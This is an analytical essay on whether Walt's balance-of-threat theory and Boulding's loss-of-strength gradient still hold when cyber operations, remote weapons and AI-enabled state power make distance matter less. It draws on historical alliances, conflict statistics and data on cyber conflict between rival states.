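# Does geographic proximity still shape threat perception when power is digital?

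## Why does balance-of-threat theory say that nearby states are more threatening?

The international relations scholar Stephen Walt introduced balance-of-threat theory, an account of how states choose their allies, in a 1985 article and developed it in a 1987 book. He argued that states ally against whichever state they find most threatening, and that they judge the threat by that state's total power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. Proximity can be measured by a shared border, a shared region or distance in kilometres. Walt held that, other things being equal, a nearby state is more threatening than a distant one because power projection, the ability to use force or pressure away from one's own territory, declines with distance.

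Walt wrote with armies, fleets and aircraft in mind. Governments can now also break into computers on another continent, steer armed drones by satellite, or order a company to cut off foreign customers who run their hospitals and ministries on its servers. If these tools work equally well at any distance, and if artificial intelligence makes them much stronger, a faraway state with the best AI might look as threatening as the country next door. Whether it does depends first on why Walt thought distance mattered.

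### Threat rather than power

Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, amended Kenneth Waltz's 1979 argument that states tend to join the weaker side in a rivalry because the stronger side endangers them. Walt kept the core of this argument, reasoning that a state that fails to curb a rising power early may be unable to do so later, and that a state that joins the dominant power has to trust in its "continued benevolence". Resisting a threatening state, alone or with allies, is called balancing, and aligning with it is called bandwagoning. Many governments take a middle course called hedging, in which they reduce their exposure to a threatening state without opposing it.

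Waltz's version could not explain the Cold War. Walt (1988) collected figures in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* showing that in 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%. The United States was also ahead at sea, in the air and in deliverable atomic weapons. If states balanced against power alone, Western Europe should have allied with the Soviet Union. Walt's four sources of threat are an attempt to explain why it allied with the United States instead.

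Total power is the sum of a state's resources, such as population, industry, armed forces and technology. Fear of a rival's total power shaped American policy after 1945, when the diplomat George Kennan and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that no single hostile state should control the industrial regions of Europe and Asia.

Pakistan is a clear example of how proximity shapes threat perception. In the 1950s it allied with the United States because it wanted a partner against neighboring India, while the United States wanted one against the Soviet Union. Mohammed Ayub Khan, who commanded Pakistan's army and later became president, attributed the decision to Indian hostility: "we had to look for allies to secure our position".

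Offensive capability is the ability to threaten another state's territory or sovereignty at an acceptable cost, and it depends on the kind of forces a state has as well as their number. Before the First World War, Germany's army could not reach Britain, but the battle fleet it began building around 1900 could, and that fleet helped push Britain towards France and Russia. *The Origins of Alliances* (Walt, 1987) counts the Anglo-Russian entente of 1907 among the alignments that German leaders thought impossible but that their own actions brought about.

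Intentions explain why a coalition may form against the weaker side. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. They stayed allied because Germany's conduct made it more dangerous than its resources alone would have.

Walt offered no formula for combining the four factors. He conceded that a "balance of threats" would be hard to measure, but replied that the balance of power is hard to measure too. That is fair as far as it goes, but the theory still doesn't specify how much extra power makes up for an extra thousand kilometres, so a determined reader can fit almost any alliance to it afterwards. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, cites critics who regard Walt's amendment as a mere change of terms that rescues a flawed theory. The theory is more reliable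 for comparing two states that differ mainly in distance.

### The argument from distance

Balance-of-threat theory holds that a state is dangerous to others to the extent that it can use its strength against them. That strength declines with distance because it is harder to deliver farther from home. The economist Kenneth Boulding named this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes how he drew it as lines sloping away from each country's home. So if two states are equally strong, equally armed for attack and equally hostile, the nearer one is the greater danger, and alliances should form in response to it first.

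Long before Walt, the ancient Indian writer on statecraft Kautilya also linked proximity to threat. He pictured a ruler's surroundings as rings in which the immediate neighbour is an enemy and the neighbour's neighbour is a friend. But ORF's *A Kautilyan View of India's Non-Zero-Sum Game in the Neighbourhood* points out that he sorted neighbours into enemies, friends and vassals.

A debate in Sicily in the winter of 415–414 BC is closer to Walt's own problem. Athens had invaded the island, and both Athens and the powerful Sicilian city of Syracuse sent envoys to ask the small city of Camarina for support. The American Interest's *Do states align with or against the power they fear the most?* (2017) retells the exchange from Thucydides. The Syracusan envoy warned that Athens was far away, while Syracuse was close and would remember who had helped its enemy. The Athenian agreed about the geography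 but argued that Syracuse was the danger because it was large and near, so Camarina should side with a distant sea power that could not easily hold it down. Both envoys assumed that Camarina had more to fear from its neighbour than from Athens.

The same logic makes a distant great power attractive as an ally. During the Second World War, the Shah of Iran told American officials that he valued the United States because it had "no contiguous frontiers" with his country and, he believed, no selfish ends there. Distance has also reassured Americans. In *Offshore Balancing*, Mearsheimer and Walt (2016) call the United States the luckiest great power in modern history because it has had no threatening adversary in its own region for two centuries and two oceans separate it from distant powers.

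Neighbours also have more to quarrel about, which makes them more threatening regardless of reach. India and Pakistan fell out over Kashmir, water rights, financial compensation and the line of their border. India and China fought over a mountain frontier in 1962. Such disputes feed hostile intentions, and better long-range technology would not create a border dispute between distant states such as Brazil and Pakistan. If proximity still predicts fear in a digital age, these disputes may be part of the reason.

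### What Walt found in the Middle East and Southwest Asia

Walt's main evidence came from the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, where he studied 36 alliances involving 86 national decisions. Balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, and the region's states balanced mostly against one another. The monarchies of Jordan, Iraq and Saudi Arabia worried about Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser, and Egypt and Syria worried about Israel. These governments took Soviet or American arms and money to deal with each other, while the two superpowers, by far the strongest states in the world, recruited Middle Eastern allies against each other.

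Nasser put pressure on other Arab rulers largely through propaganda, much of it by radio, that appealed directly to their subjects. Radio needed no army behind it, yet the governments that feared it were mostly Arab ones, because their subjects understood the language and many shared the cause. This matters for digital power because a means of pressure can travel easily and still have its main effect in one region.

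The 1988 article extended the test to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Iran and Turkey bordered the Soviet Union, so their threatening neighbour was a superpower, and both turned to the distant United States. Iran did so before it had any firm promise of help. In early October 1946 Washington held that Iran was primarily responsible for its own independence. On 17 October the Shah ordered his prime minister to expel the pro-Soviet Tudeh party from the cabinet, and the Americans did not announce a sale of military equipment until 28 October. Some historians give more credit for the expulsion to the American ambassador, who had been urging it in private. India and Pakistan, by contrast, treated the superpowers as suppliers and worried chiefly about each other and, in India's case, about China.

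This is good evidence that neighbours drove alliance choices, but weaker evidence that distance was the reason. The remote superpowers were mostly courting these states with weapons and loans, whereas the neighbours had invaded them, claimed their land or tried to topple their governments. Because distance and friendliness went together, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Why a frightened neighbour may give in

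Proximity makes a state more threatening, but it can also make its neighbours less likely to balance against it. A small state beside a great power may be overrun before help arrives, and its own forces may add too little to a coalition to be worth the risk. According to Wikisum's *Walt*, a student summary of the book, Walt expects states to bandwagon when they are much weaker than the threat, when no allies are within reach, or when a war is already under way. Camarina, for example, was much weaker than Syracuse. According to Thucydides, it feared Syracuse more because the two were neighbours, and for that reason declared itself neutral while sending Syracuse a little help.

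Finland shows that a state's response to a powerful neighbour can change even when geography does not. After 1944 it accommodated the Soviet Union so closely that "Finlandization" became a word for what Western governments feared might happen to the rest of Europe. On 4 April 2023 it became the 31st member of NATO (Rahmati, 2023, *Finland's membership in NATO*). Finland still had a long border with Russia, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed what Finns believed about Russian intentions, and a strong alliance was willing to admit them. Much earlier, Cuba and Nicaragua broke the pattern of small states accommodating powerful neighbours by allying with the Soviet Union against the United States, and Walt listed them as exceptions.

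Other scholars doubt that fear is the right starting point. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that interests explain whom states join more than power or threat does, and that some states join the stronger side for a share of the gains. Fiammenghi argues that a state becomes safer as it grows, then less safe as others combine against it, and finally safer again once it is so strong that no coalition could defeat it and the rest can only bandwagon. If he is right, a very large lead in technology might produce fewer opposing alliances than a modest one, even if other states were no less afraid.

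### If some power does not fade with distance

Walt includes proximity because he argues that power weakens with distance, so his reason applies only to forms of power that do. McCallion (2024) similarly argues in *Grand strategy* that how well distance protects a country depends on the military technology of the day. If some form of power is equally strong anywhere on earth, proximity should stop mattering for that form, though total power, offensive capability and intentions would still count.

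The three digital means that matter here are cyber operations, remotely run or autonomous weapons, and control over cloud services and AI models. The states best placed to use them are the AI leaders, meaning states that host the developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) and have legal power over those developers. The AI leaders are currently the United States and, some months behind, China.

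Even if digital power ignores distance, a nearby state remains more threatening than an equally strong distant one, because the neighbour has digital power too. Suppose two hostile states each have 100 units of conventional strength, but only 40 of the distant state's units can get across an ocean. The neighbour is then two and a half times as dangerous. If each state also has 20 units of digital strength that arrive undiminished, the neighbour can use 120 units and the distant state 60, so the ratio falls to two. The distant state would need 80 digital units, four times as many as the neighbour, to be equally dangerous. These numbers are invented, and digital and conventional strength can't really be added together, but the general pattern holds. Digital power reduces the advantage of being close in proportion to its share of a state's total power, and a distant state closes the gap entirely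 only if it also has far more digital strength than the neighbour.

If governments everywhere grow more afraid of a distant country that leads in AI, they may be reacting to its greater total power, as Walt would expect even if distance mattered as much as ever. To show that proximity has lost its effect, one would have to find that near and distant countries with similar relations to the AI leader fear it equally.

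### Harm, fear and alliances

Arguments about AI and security often conflate the claims that distant states can do more harm than before, that others fear them more, and that others ally against them. Each can be true without the next. In 1950 the United States could have done more damage to Western Europe than any other distant state, but Western Europeans sought its protection. Camarina feared Syracuse but helped it by sending cavalry.

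The claim about harm concerns capability, so the evidence for it is physical and economic. The relevant facts are what an attack from far away destroyed or interrupted, how long recovery took, and whether the attacker needed agents, bases or launch sites near the target. A state's wish to do harm is irrelevant here, as are other people's beliefs about it.

The claim that nearby states provoke more fear is only about beliefs. Opinion surveys and governments' published threat assessments and defence plans can help test it, as long as the comparison is between countries at different distances from the same state and accounts for their past dealings with it. An alarming demonstration of what an AI model can do is evidence of fear only once somebody reacts to it.

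The evidence on the claim about alliances comes from what governments do, including treaties, foreign bases, joint exercises, and arms purchases, and above all from which state they direct these measures against. Actions are harder to fake than statements, but they are a poor measure of fear because a frightened government may find no partner or may judge resistance hopeless. A country that moves its official data off American servers but keeps American troops on its soil is hedging, and counting it as an ally against the United States would be a mistake.

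## How does distance weaken military power, and has technology ended that before?

Kenneth Boulding set out the loss-of-strength gradient in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, quotes his summary, "the further, the weaker". A state is strongest at home. As its forces move away, supplies take longer to reach them, breakdowns accumulate and more troops have to guard the route. Demarest and colleagues guess that an American soldier's lunch in Arghandab, Afghanistan, might have cost $130 after being trucked from Karachi, while a Taliban fighter's might have cost $10.

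### Boulding's model

Boulding started with two states on a single line. Call their home strengths A and B and the distance between them D, and let each lose c units of strength for every kilometre from home. At a point x kilometres from the first state, that state can use A − cx. The second state is D − x kilometres from the same point, so it can use B − c(D − x). The two are equally strong where

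x = D/2 + (A − B)/(2c)

If the two states are equally strong at home, the boundary lies halfway between them. If the first is stronger, the boundary shifts towards the second, and it shifts further when the gap in strength is larger or the loss per kilometre is smaller. Each state is stronger on its own side of the boundary, and Boulding called that area its sphere of influence. When A − B is greater than cD, the first state is stronger even on the other's home ground. Boulding said the weaker state is then not "unconditionally viable", meaning it survives only as long as the stronger one lets it.

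A state can push the boundary outwards by adding strength, but its rival can cancel each extra unit with one of its own. At a forward base, the state's usable strength rises back to whatever it keeps there, then declines again with distance from the base. Demarest and colleagues explain that Boulding therefore thought it made more sense for the United States to station troops in Europe than to enlarge its total forces, including intercontinental missiles. A fleet serves as a mobile base, and Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) argue in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics* that naval mobility lets states fight farther from home.

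A state can also push the boundary outwards by reducing how much strength it loses over distance. If transport becomes cheaper for everybody, the rate of loss, c, falls for both states, but the stronger one gains because the weaker state's only advantage was being close. At c = 0, the stronger state is stronger everywhere. So a technology that reduces this loss favours large powers over small ones, even when both have it.

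In *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1963) found Boulding's model too simple. He pointed out that if distance were measured in transport costs instead of kilometres, the gradient would become part of the definition of distance. By that measure, a port across an ocean may be closer than a valley behind a mountain range. He also objected that the model has no uncertainty, so it can't represent Germany's gamble on a quick victory over France in 1914, and that a model of two countries probably can't explain how the American colonies won independence. Boulding admitted that strength is hard to measure, and by 1989 he considered measuring it "virtually impossible". The model is good for working out the direction of a change's effect but poor for predicting its size.

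### A neighbour and a distant AI leader

The following numbers illustrate Boulding's model, not a formula of Walt's. Suppose a country faces a hostile neighbour of strength 40, 500 km away, and an equally hostile AI leader of strength 100, 8,000 km away. Each loses 10 units of strength per 1,000 km. The neighbour can bring 35 units to bear and the AI leader 20, so the neighbour is the greater danger although it is less than half as strong. Now suppose digital means remove part of this loss for both.

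| Share of the loss removed | Neighbour arrives with | AI leader arrives with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 20 |
| One fifth | 36 | 36 |
| Half | 37.5 | 60 |
| All | 40 | 100 |

If a fifth of the loss of strength over distance is removed, the AI leader and the neighbour are equally strong in the country. If more is removed, the AI leader is stronger. Boulding's formula gives the same result. If the country lies on a straight line between the two states, they are 8,500 km apart, and the boundary between their spheres of influence starts out 7,250 km from the AI leader. The country is 8,000 km from the AI leader, so it falls inside the neighbour's sphere. Removing a fifth of the loss moves the boundary exactly to the country's location.

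The low figure of a fifth depends on the numbers chosen and on the shape of the line. If the neighbour's strength were 60, digital means would have to remove almost half the loss. If strength fell by a constant percentage per kilometre, and the AI leader still arrived with 20 units before any digital help, the rate of loss would have to drop by about two fifths for the two sides to be level. And an AI leader that kept 45 of its 100 units at a base 1,000 km from the country could use 35 there without digital means. The United States has relied on such bases for decades.

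The example also leaves out intentions. If the AI leader is friendly, its 36 units help protect the country. The model treats all units as equally serious, but the neighbour's may include an army that can occupy a province, while some of the AI leader's may be the ability to black out a city or shut down a ministry's computers. Most governments would rather go a week without power than lose territory. Suppose the country considers the threat added by digital means half as serious as the rest. The AI leader then counts for 28 units and the neighbour for 35.5, so the neighbour is still clearly the greater threat. The comparison therefore depends as much on how serious digital harm is as on how far it reaches.

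### Interest and information

Boulding's gradient covers only strength. In *The U.S. Military's Real Foe* (19FortyFive, January 2021), the political scientists Patrick Hulme and Erik Gartzke argued that a state also cares less and knows less about distant places. On their account, even a country that could move its whole army across the world at no cost would fight worse there than at home.

Distance reduces people's interest in a conflict, and with it their resolve. A danger close to home alarms people more than an equal danger far away, so they will sacrifice more to remove it. Hulme and Gartzke's main example is Vietnam, where the United States could deploy the full force of a superpower but struggled to persuade Americans to support a war in a place many had never heard of, while the Vietnamese were fighting in and for their own country. They cite Andrew Mack, who argued in *Why Big Nations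 Lose Small Wars* that insurgents win by wearing down their opponent's political ability to keep fighting.

Information decays with distance because a faraway state finds it harder to collect facts and understand them. Despite its satellites and enormous intelligence budget, the United States took nearly a decade to find Osama bin Laden, wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction, and misjudged the pace of North Korea's nuclear programme. The Korean War shows how much harm such errors can do. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 after mixed signals about whether the United States would intervene. American forces later pushed north without recognising the signs that China would enter the war. The fighting lasted three years and ended with the two sides roughly where they had started.

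Not all of these failures come from distance. A government that hides a weapons programme also hides it from its neighbours, and China may have deliberately feigned weakness in 1950, as Hulme and Gartzke acknowledge. The claim about interest is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake.

Hulme and Gartzke's statistical study *The Tyranny of Distance* examined American military contests and found that the United States' results had worsened over time. The decline remained when they excluded conflicts within states, so it isn't fully explained by the usual account, which is that since the Second World War the United States has fought more often in civil wars and insurgencies, which are hard for outsiders to win. Distance from home was the best predictor of how a contest ended.

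This evidence covers a single country, whose wars moved farther away over the decades. The effect of distance is therefore hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed, including the enemies, the weapons and Washington's aims. A country without strong enemies nearby will also tend to fight far away over matters that are not vital to it. That fits the argument about interest, but it means the study can't show how much of the decline comes from each of the three losses.

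### Taiwan

Taiwan is about 160 km from mainland China and more than 11,000 km from the continental United States. Hulme and Gartzke use it to show all three losses. On strength, they cite Admiral Phil Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, who held that China's military was far inferior overall but could claim rough parity close to its own shores. In Boulding's terms, the point of equal strength had moved near the Chinese coast. During the 1996 crisis it was clear that the United States could help repel a Chinese attack, but by 2021 military professionals were much less sure.

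On interest, Beijing has said consistently and emphatically that it intends to recover the island, while American willingness to fight for it is uncertain. On information, Washington follows a policy of strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving open what it would do. Hulme and Gartzke consider the information problem the most dangerous of the three. But it is an odd example of a loss caused by distance, because an American president could end the ambiguity with one speech.

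Distance also protects Taiwan from China. An invading force would need to control the air and sea, then land troops and cargo under fire on beaches full of mines and obstacles. Hulme and Gartzke conclude that distance has considerable effects even across the narrow Taiwan Strait. Malicious code can reach Taipei as easily from California as from Fujian, but troops would have to cross the strait to take or hold the island.

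### Which of the losses could digital means reduce?

Digital technology can reduce the loss of strength over distance, but only for capabilities that travel as data. An intrusion into a power company's network, or an order to suspend a ministry's cloud account, crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second, while an armoured brigade still needs ships, ports, fuel and food. Even a cyber operation may weaken with distance if it depends on knowledge or access that is easier to get nearby.

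The loss of information looks easier to reduce, because satellites and intercepted messages already bring in far more material than human analysts can read, and AI models can translate and sort it. But most of Hulme and Gartzke's examples are failures of interpretation by a country that already had the best sensors in the world. In 1950 American commanders had ominous signals about China but missed what they meant. Better collection would not have been enough, though an AI model with no stake in the advance might have interpreted the signals more soberly.

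Digital means do little to make a distant quarrel matter more to the people who would bear the burden of it, but they can reduce that burden. A government that puts no soldiers at risk needs less public support, so a smaller interest may be enough to start an attack. That interest may not be enough to continue the attack after the target hits back, because the target still has more at stake. An attack that demands little of the attacker is also weak evidence of resolve, since a state with only a passing interest could have launched it too.

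A neighbouring state can use the same satellites and models as a distant one, and it usually starts with more people who speak the language and know the country. Digital tools would therefore narrow the information gap between near and distant states but not necessarily close it, and most of the gap in interest would remain.

### Distance and the risk of war

Statistical studies of conflict usually compare pairs of states, called dyads, year by year. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, examined every pair from 1816 to 1965 and tested seven conditions that might make war more likely, including equal power, a lack of democracy and heavy militarisation. When he considered all seven together, sharing a border or lying close across water mattered most.

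Pickering measured distance more carefully, drawing new maps for each year from 1946 to 2010 so that distances changed whenever borders did. He calculated ten kinds of distance between states, including those between their nearest points and between their capitals. His data on war covered 553,274 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) from 1946 to 2001, of which 294, or about one in 1,900, were years of war. He estimated that the odds of war were about 27% lower for each additional 1,000 km between two states' nearest points. The estimate includes no other variables, so it also reflects whatever else neighbours have in common, such as disputed borders.

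The size of the effect depends heavily on how distance is measured, so a multiple quoted without its measure is hard to interpret. Pickering also compared close pairs of states with remote ones (the 5th and 95th percentiles of distance). From 1946 to 1998, close pairs were about 5 times as likely to have a militarised dispute when he measured between nearest points, 24 times when he measured between capitals, and 33 times when he used average distance.

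Border disputes explain part of this. *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992* finds that disputes over land were more likely to end in war than disputes over policies or regimes. But Buhaug and Gleditsch (2006), in *The Death of Distance?*, reject territory as the whole explanation. They found that distance continued to influence disputes and wars as the world economy became more integrated, and that it affected states with open, globalised economies as much as others. A hostile neighbourhood also raised a state's risk of conflict.

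These studies measure who fights whom, not who fears whom, and Boulding's model implies that a state can fear another without fighting it. Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, notes that under this model battles should occur where the two sides' projected strengths are similar, and a defender facing a clearly stronger force should yield without violence. A state frightened enough to yield would therefore not appear in records of war.

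Jonathan Markowitz and Christopher Fariss come closer to measuring threat. For *Power, proximity, and democracy* (2018), they scored each state yearly on the geopolitical competition it faced. The score combines the state's location relative to all others, the economic power of those others and how compatible their interests are with its own. Markowitz and Fariss then compared the score with the tonnage of each state's naval ships, their measure of power projection. The score helped explain which states invested in navies. They use this to explain why only one of the many rich countries after the Cold War could project military power worldwide. Because the score mixes location, wealth and interests, the result supports Walt's general approach more than his specific claim about distance. It also suggests that a rich, distant state may have limited military reach because it lacks rivals, and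 that its reach could grow quickly once it has some.

The loss-of-strength gradient also bears on an old disagreement over whether wars are more likely between equals or when one side is much stronger. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that comparisons which ignore the gradient get the two sides' relative power wrong. In the worked example, the AI leader has two and a half times the neighbour's total strength, but the two are equal at 7,250 km from the leader's home, and the leader is weaker closer to the neighbour. A researcher who used only national totals would wrongly classify a clash at 7,250 km as lopsided.

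### Earlier forecasts that distance would stop mattering

Boulding expected his gradient to become less important. By the mid-1960s he saw a military revolution under way. Transport was getting much cheaper, which would reduce the strength lost per kilometre, and missiles and aircraft had so much more range that a state could strike without moving an army. By his formula, fewer states would then be safe on their home ground. But he noted that a longer-range weapon is harder to aim and its effects are harder to observe. Schelling replied that armies had lost control at much shorter distances. During the Battle of the Marne in 1914, German headquarters had almost no contact with its units. It sent a lieutenant colonel to the front with full powers, and he ordered the retreat.

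In a talk at Elsinore in September 1967, Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist long associated with the RAND Corporation, attacked George Kennan's view that a country's power declines in proportion to distance (*Strength, Interest and New Technologies*, Wohlstetter 1968). He drew on studies of the supplies that rival powers could deliver to possible war zones. On the Thailand-Laos border, the United States could bring in four times as much from 13,700 km away as China could from 720 km. In parts of Iran, the United States could deliver about as much as the neighbouring Soviet Union.

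He argued that both sides could carry far more to a region than they could move around inside it. Local ports, roads, railways, terrain and climate set that limit, and they could favour either side. In the Himalayas, each side could have delivered only a few tons a day to its troops at the front, so it hardly mattered that American ships could land 200,000 tons a day at Calcutta. Long-distance transport was also cheap. If Korea had been 3,200 km farther from the United States, the extra distance would have added less than 0.3% to the annual cost of the war.

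Wohlstetter expected the technology of the 1970s to reduce the effect of distance further. The C-5A transport aircraft would carry cargo at a tenth of the DC-3's cost per ton-mile. Communications satellites would make the distance between two ground stations irrelevant, and governments would be able to control faraway wars in detail from home. He argued only that a straight line described the effect of distance badly, not that distance had no effect. He also warned that potential enemies would gain reach.

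Much of this came true. Satellites now let commanders watch and direct operations on another continent. Cheap transport also seems to extend military reach. *Going the Distance* (Markowitz and Fariss, 2013) studied the period from 1870 to 1936 as a whole, then individual militarised disputes from 1870 to 2000, and found that states send forces more often and farther when doing so becomes cheaper. However, large aircraft did not replace ships. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, about 85% of the dry cargo sent to the region went by sea.

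Wohlstetter's figures show how much each side could deliver, but they largely leave out the effect of enemy attacks on the ships, ports and airfields along the way. The historian Patrick Porter makes this objection to the whole idea of a shrinking world in *The Global Village Myth* (2015). As McCallion explains it, Porter separates physical distance, which modern transport has compressed, from strategic distance, which is how hard it is to project force against somebody who resists. The technologies that help an attacker travel also help a defender detect and strike the attacker from far away. Chinese missiles can now hit American bases on Okinawa and as far out as Guam, so a fleet bound for Taiwan would come under fire much earlier than in 1996. The forward bases that Boulding saw as a remedy for the gradient have become targets. Some analysts, including Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich,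 think these missile-based defences are less formidable than their reputation suggests, but few doubt that they make power projection harder.

Missiles are the best precedent for digital means because the forecast that technology would overcome distance was right for them. An intercontinental missile can destroy a distant city about as thoroughly as a nearby one. That changed relations between the nuclear powers enormously, but the Middle Eastern and South Asian governments Walt studied went on choosing allies mainly against their neighbours long after both superpowers could have destroyed them. Missiles can punish or deter, but they are of little use for taking a province or installing a friendly government. If digital means are similar, they could make distant states much more dangerous in one respect and still leave neighbours as the main worry.

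Buhaug and Gleditsch give another reason why such forecasts fail. When travel and communication get cheaper, they get cheaper over short distances too, so relative costs stay the same and it remains easier to trade or fight with a neighbour than with a country on the other side of the world. This is a good argument about ships and aircraft, which burn more fuel the farther they go. It is weaker for Wohlstetter's satellites and for the internet, where sending a message 10,000 km costs practically the same as sending it 100 km. Buhaug and Gleditsch also considered whether a virtual world would finally break the link between distance and conflict. They predicted that it would not, but they were writing in 2006, before governments ran their ministries on foreign cloud services.

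## Do cyberattacks ignore distance?

Cyber operations are the most likely exception to the rule that power weakens with distance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 traits that other scholars have ascribed to cyber conflict, including that it puts every country's sources of power within immediate reach of other continents. Yet most of the cyber disputes that researchers first recorded between rival states were regional. This pattern is better explained by neighbours having more reasons to attack each other than by distance, although distance does make a few parts of an operation harder. AI has made attacks much cheaper, mainly by replacing skilled labour, which could already work from anywhere.

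### What an attacker needs

To carry out a cyber operation, a state needs a motive, knowledge of the target, access to its systems, skilled people, and a way to turn access into the effect it wants.

States have fewer motives to attack distant countries, because they care less about them and have fewer disputes with them. Espionage is a partial exception, since a rich or powerful country has secrets worth stealing wherever it is. Motive also depends on things unrelated to geography. Hunter, Albert and colleagues (2022) studied 143 states from 2005 to 2013 and found that democratic institutions made a state less likely to start cyberattacks.

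Offices all over the world run the same few operating systems and browsers, so a flaw in one of them is equally useful against targets in Peru and Poland. But an attacker may also need to know which contractor maintains a water plant, who approves a ministry's payments, or which of a thousand stolen files matters. People who speak the language and follow the country's politics can work this out more easily, and neighbours often do both. Distance is only a rough guide to this familiarity, since a British analyst would probably understand an Australian ministry better than a Hungarian one.

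Attackers mostly gain access through the internet, where distance makes no practical difference. The main exceptions are systems with no outside connection, which an attacker has to reach in person or through equipment being delivered to the site. Lohn notes that a foreign state may recruit an insider. A neighbouring state may find recruiting easier if people cross the border to work, but a great power has embassies and businesses almost everywhere.

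The skilled people who carry out cyberattacks can stay in their own country, so in Boulding's terms they lose almost no strength with distance. States are limited by how many such people they can train and keep, which favours large and rich states at any distance.

Once spies have access to a network, they only need to copy the files to succeed. Disruption is harder because the victim starts repairing the damage at once. An attacker that wants a blackout to help it seize territory also needs troops nearby.

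Russia's war against Ukraine shows that a nearby attacker can add conventional strikes to cyberattacks. *Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics* (Clipea, 2026) cites a review by Aviv and Ferri, who found that 75–85% of the cyberattacks on Ukraine flooded servers with traffic to make them unreachable, while only 2–3% involved highly destructive software that wipes data. Where cyberattacks did little to Ukraine's digital infrastructure, Russia struck data centres and telecommunications sites with conventional weapons. A distant state without long-range forces could not have done that. But proximity didn't make the cyberattacks very useful in battle. Clipea also cites Kostyuk and Zhukov, who found little coordination between cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine or Syria, and little effect on the battlefield.

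### Who attacks whom

Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, made one of the first systematic counts of cyber operations between rival states. They found 110 incidents, which they grouped into 45 disputes. Only 20 of the 126 active pairs of rivals, about 16%, had fought online. As Valeriano and Maness had predicted, states showed restraint, with incidents limited in number and severity, and most disputes were between rivals in the same region.

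*Conflict in Cyber-Space* (Baronchelli, 2018) treated similar data for 2000–2014 as a network, with states as points and cyber incidents as links. Many states had no links because they did not use cyber tactics. In these data, Russia was the main attacker and the United States the main target, and geography appeared to influence which states were linked. As with conventional war, that finding depends on how one measures distance. Russia and the United States are about 4 km apart at their nearest islands in the Bering Strait, but their capitals are nearly 8,000 km apart.

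In 2025 Baronchelli and a co-author compared the cyber network with physical conflict between the same rivals. Clipea reports that they found states used cyber tools far less often than physical force, and that the same pair rarely used both. Russia used the two about equally, the United States relied more on force, and China was comparatively more active online. The physical conflicts included local pairs, such as Venezuela and Colombia, that had no other opponents in the data. The cyber network had no such pairs. Its 26 members were all linked, directly or through other states, so the states that fought online tended to have opponents in several places. Cyber conflict was therefore partly regional, but less local than physical conflict.

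Britain's recent experience looks much less regional. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believes that states were behind about three quarters of them. Horne named Russia, China and Iran as examples of hostile states that target essential services. None is a neighbour of Britain, and Beijing is about 8,000 km from London.

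### Limited reach or local quarrels?

Cyberattacks could follow a regional pattern because distance limits what attackers can reach, or because neighbours have more to quarrel about. In the second case, the pattern would appear even if attacks were equally easy at any distance.

Valeriano and Maness's count can't show which of these explanations is right, because it includes only rivals, and rivals tend to be neighbours. Suppose 90 of the 126 pairs were regional, as were 14 of the 20 pairs that fought online. Most cyber conflict would then be regional, but the regional share would be about 70% in both groups, so distance would have had no effect on which rivals fought online. A researcher looking for a limit on reach would have to compare pairs with equally bitter disputes at different distances.

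Countries without hostile neighbours offer a rough substitute for that comparison. The United States was the most attacked state in Baronchelli's data, and Britain faces steady attacks from far away. If distance seriously limited cyberattacks, both should be among the safest countries in the world. Iran is the strongest example, because Horne lists it beside Russia and China even though it cannot invade Britain and is neither an AI leader nor a superpower.

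Both countries are unusually attractive targets because they hold valuable secrets and are involved in disputes around the world. Their experience therefore shows only that distance does not stop a determined attacker, and distance may still make a difference. A poor state that can afford one small team may well have to choose between understanding a neighbour and understanding a country on another continent.

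Russia's choice of targets also suggests that states tend to launch cyberattacks against countries with which they already have disputes. Russia had the skill to attack almost anyone, but all except two of the states it fought online between 2000 and 2014 also had physical conflicts with it, and several of those were its neighbours.

Internet access seems to matter too. Clipea cites Kostyuk and Gartzke, who found that countries with more internet access were more likely to be involved in cyber conflict and less likely to be involved in conventional conflict. A well-connected country offers more targets and has more tools of its own, wherever it is.

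Proximity may discourage some attacks. *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, a doctoral thesis, finds signs that rivals avoid the most serious cyber activity against each other because they worry about escalation. That worry should be greatest between neighbours, since a neighbour can respond to a blackout caused by a cyberattack with artillery. If so, records of cyber conflict understate how hostile neighbours are. A distant attacker would also have an advantage it wouldn't have in a conventional war, because its victim may be able to retaliate only with another cyberattack.

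For states with large cyber forces, local disputes explain the regional pattern of cyberattacks better than limited reach does. These states lose little strength with distance unless they need physical force to achieve their goals.

### Missing attacks and uncertain culprits

All these counts cover only attacks that somebody noticed, disclosed and traced to a government. In their *Introduction* to a special issue on measuring cyber conflict, Baram, Vićić and Gartzke (2025) describe the evidence as coming from "complex, multi-causal, and often obscured settings".

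The gap could be very large. Valeriano and Maness found 110 incidents between rival states worldwide over eleven years. Three quarters of the NCSC's 200 cases is about 150 in one year, in one country, counting only critical infrastructure and the organisations around it. Part of the difference is real growth, and part comes from counting rules, because the NCSC handles many incidents that never become public. A researcher who relied on news reports would miss most of those.

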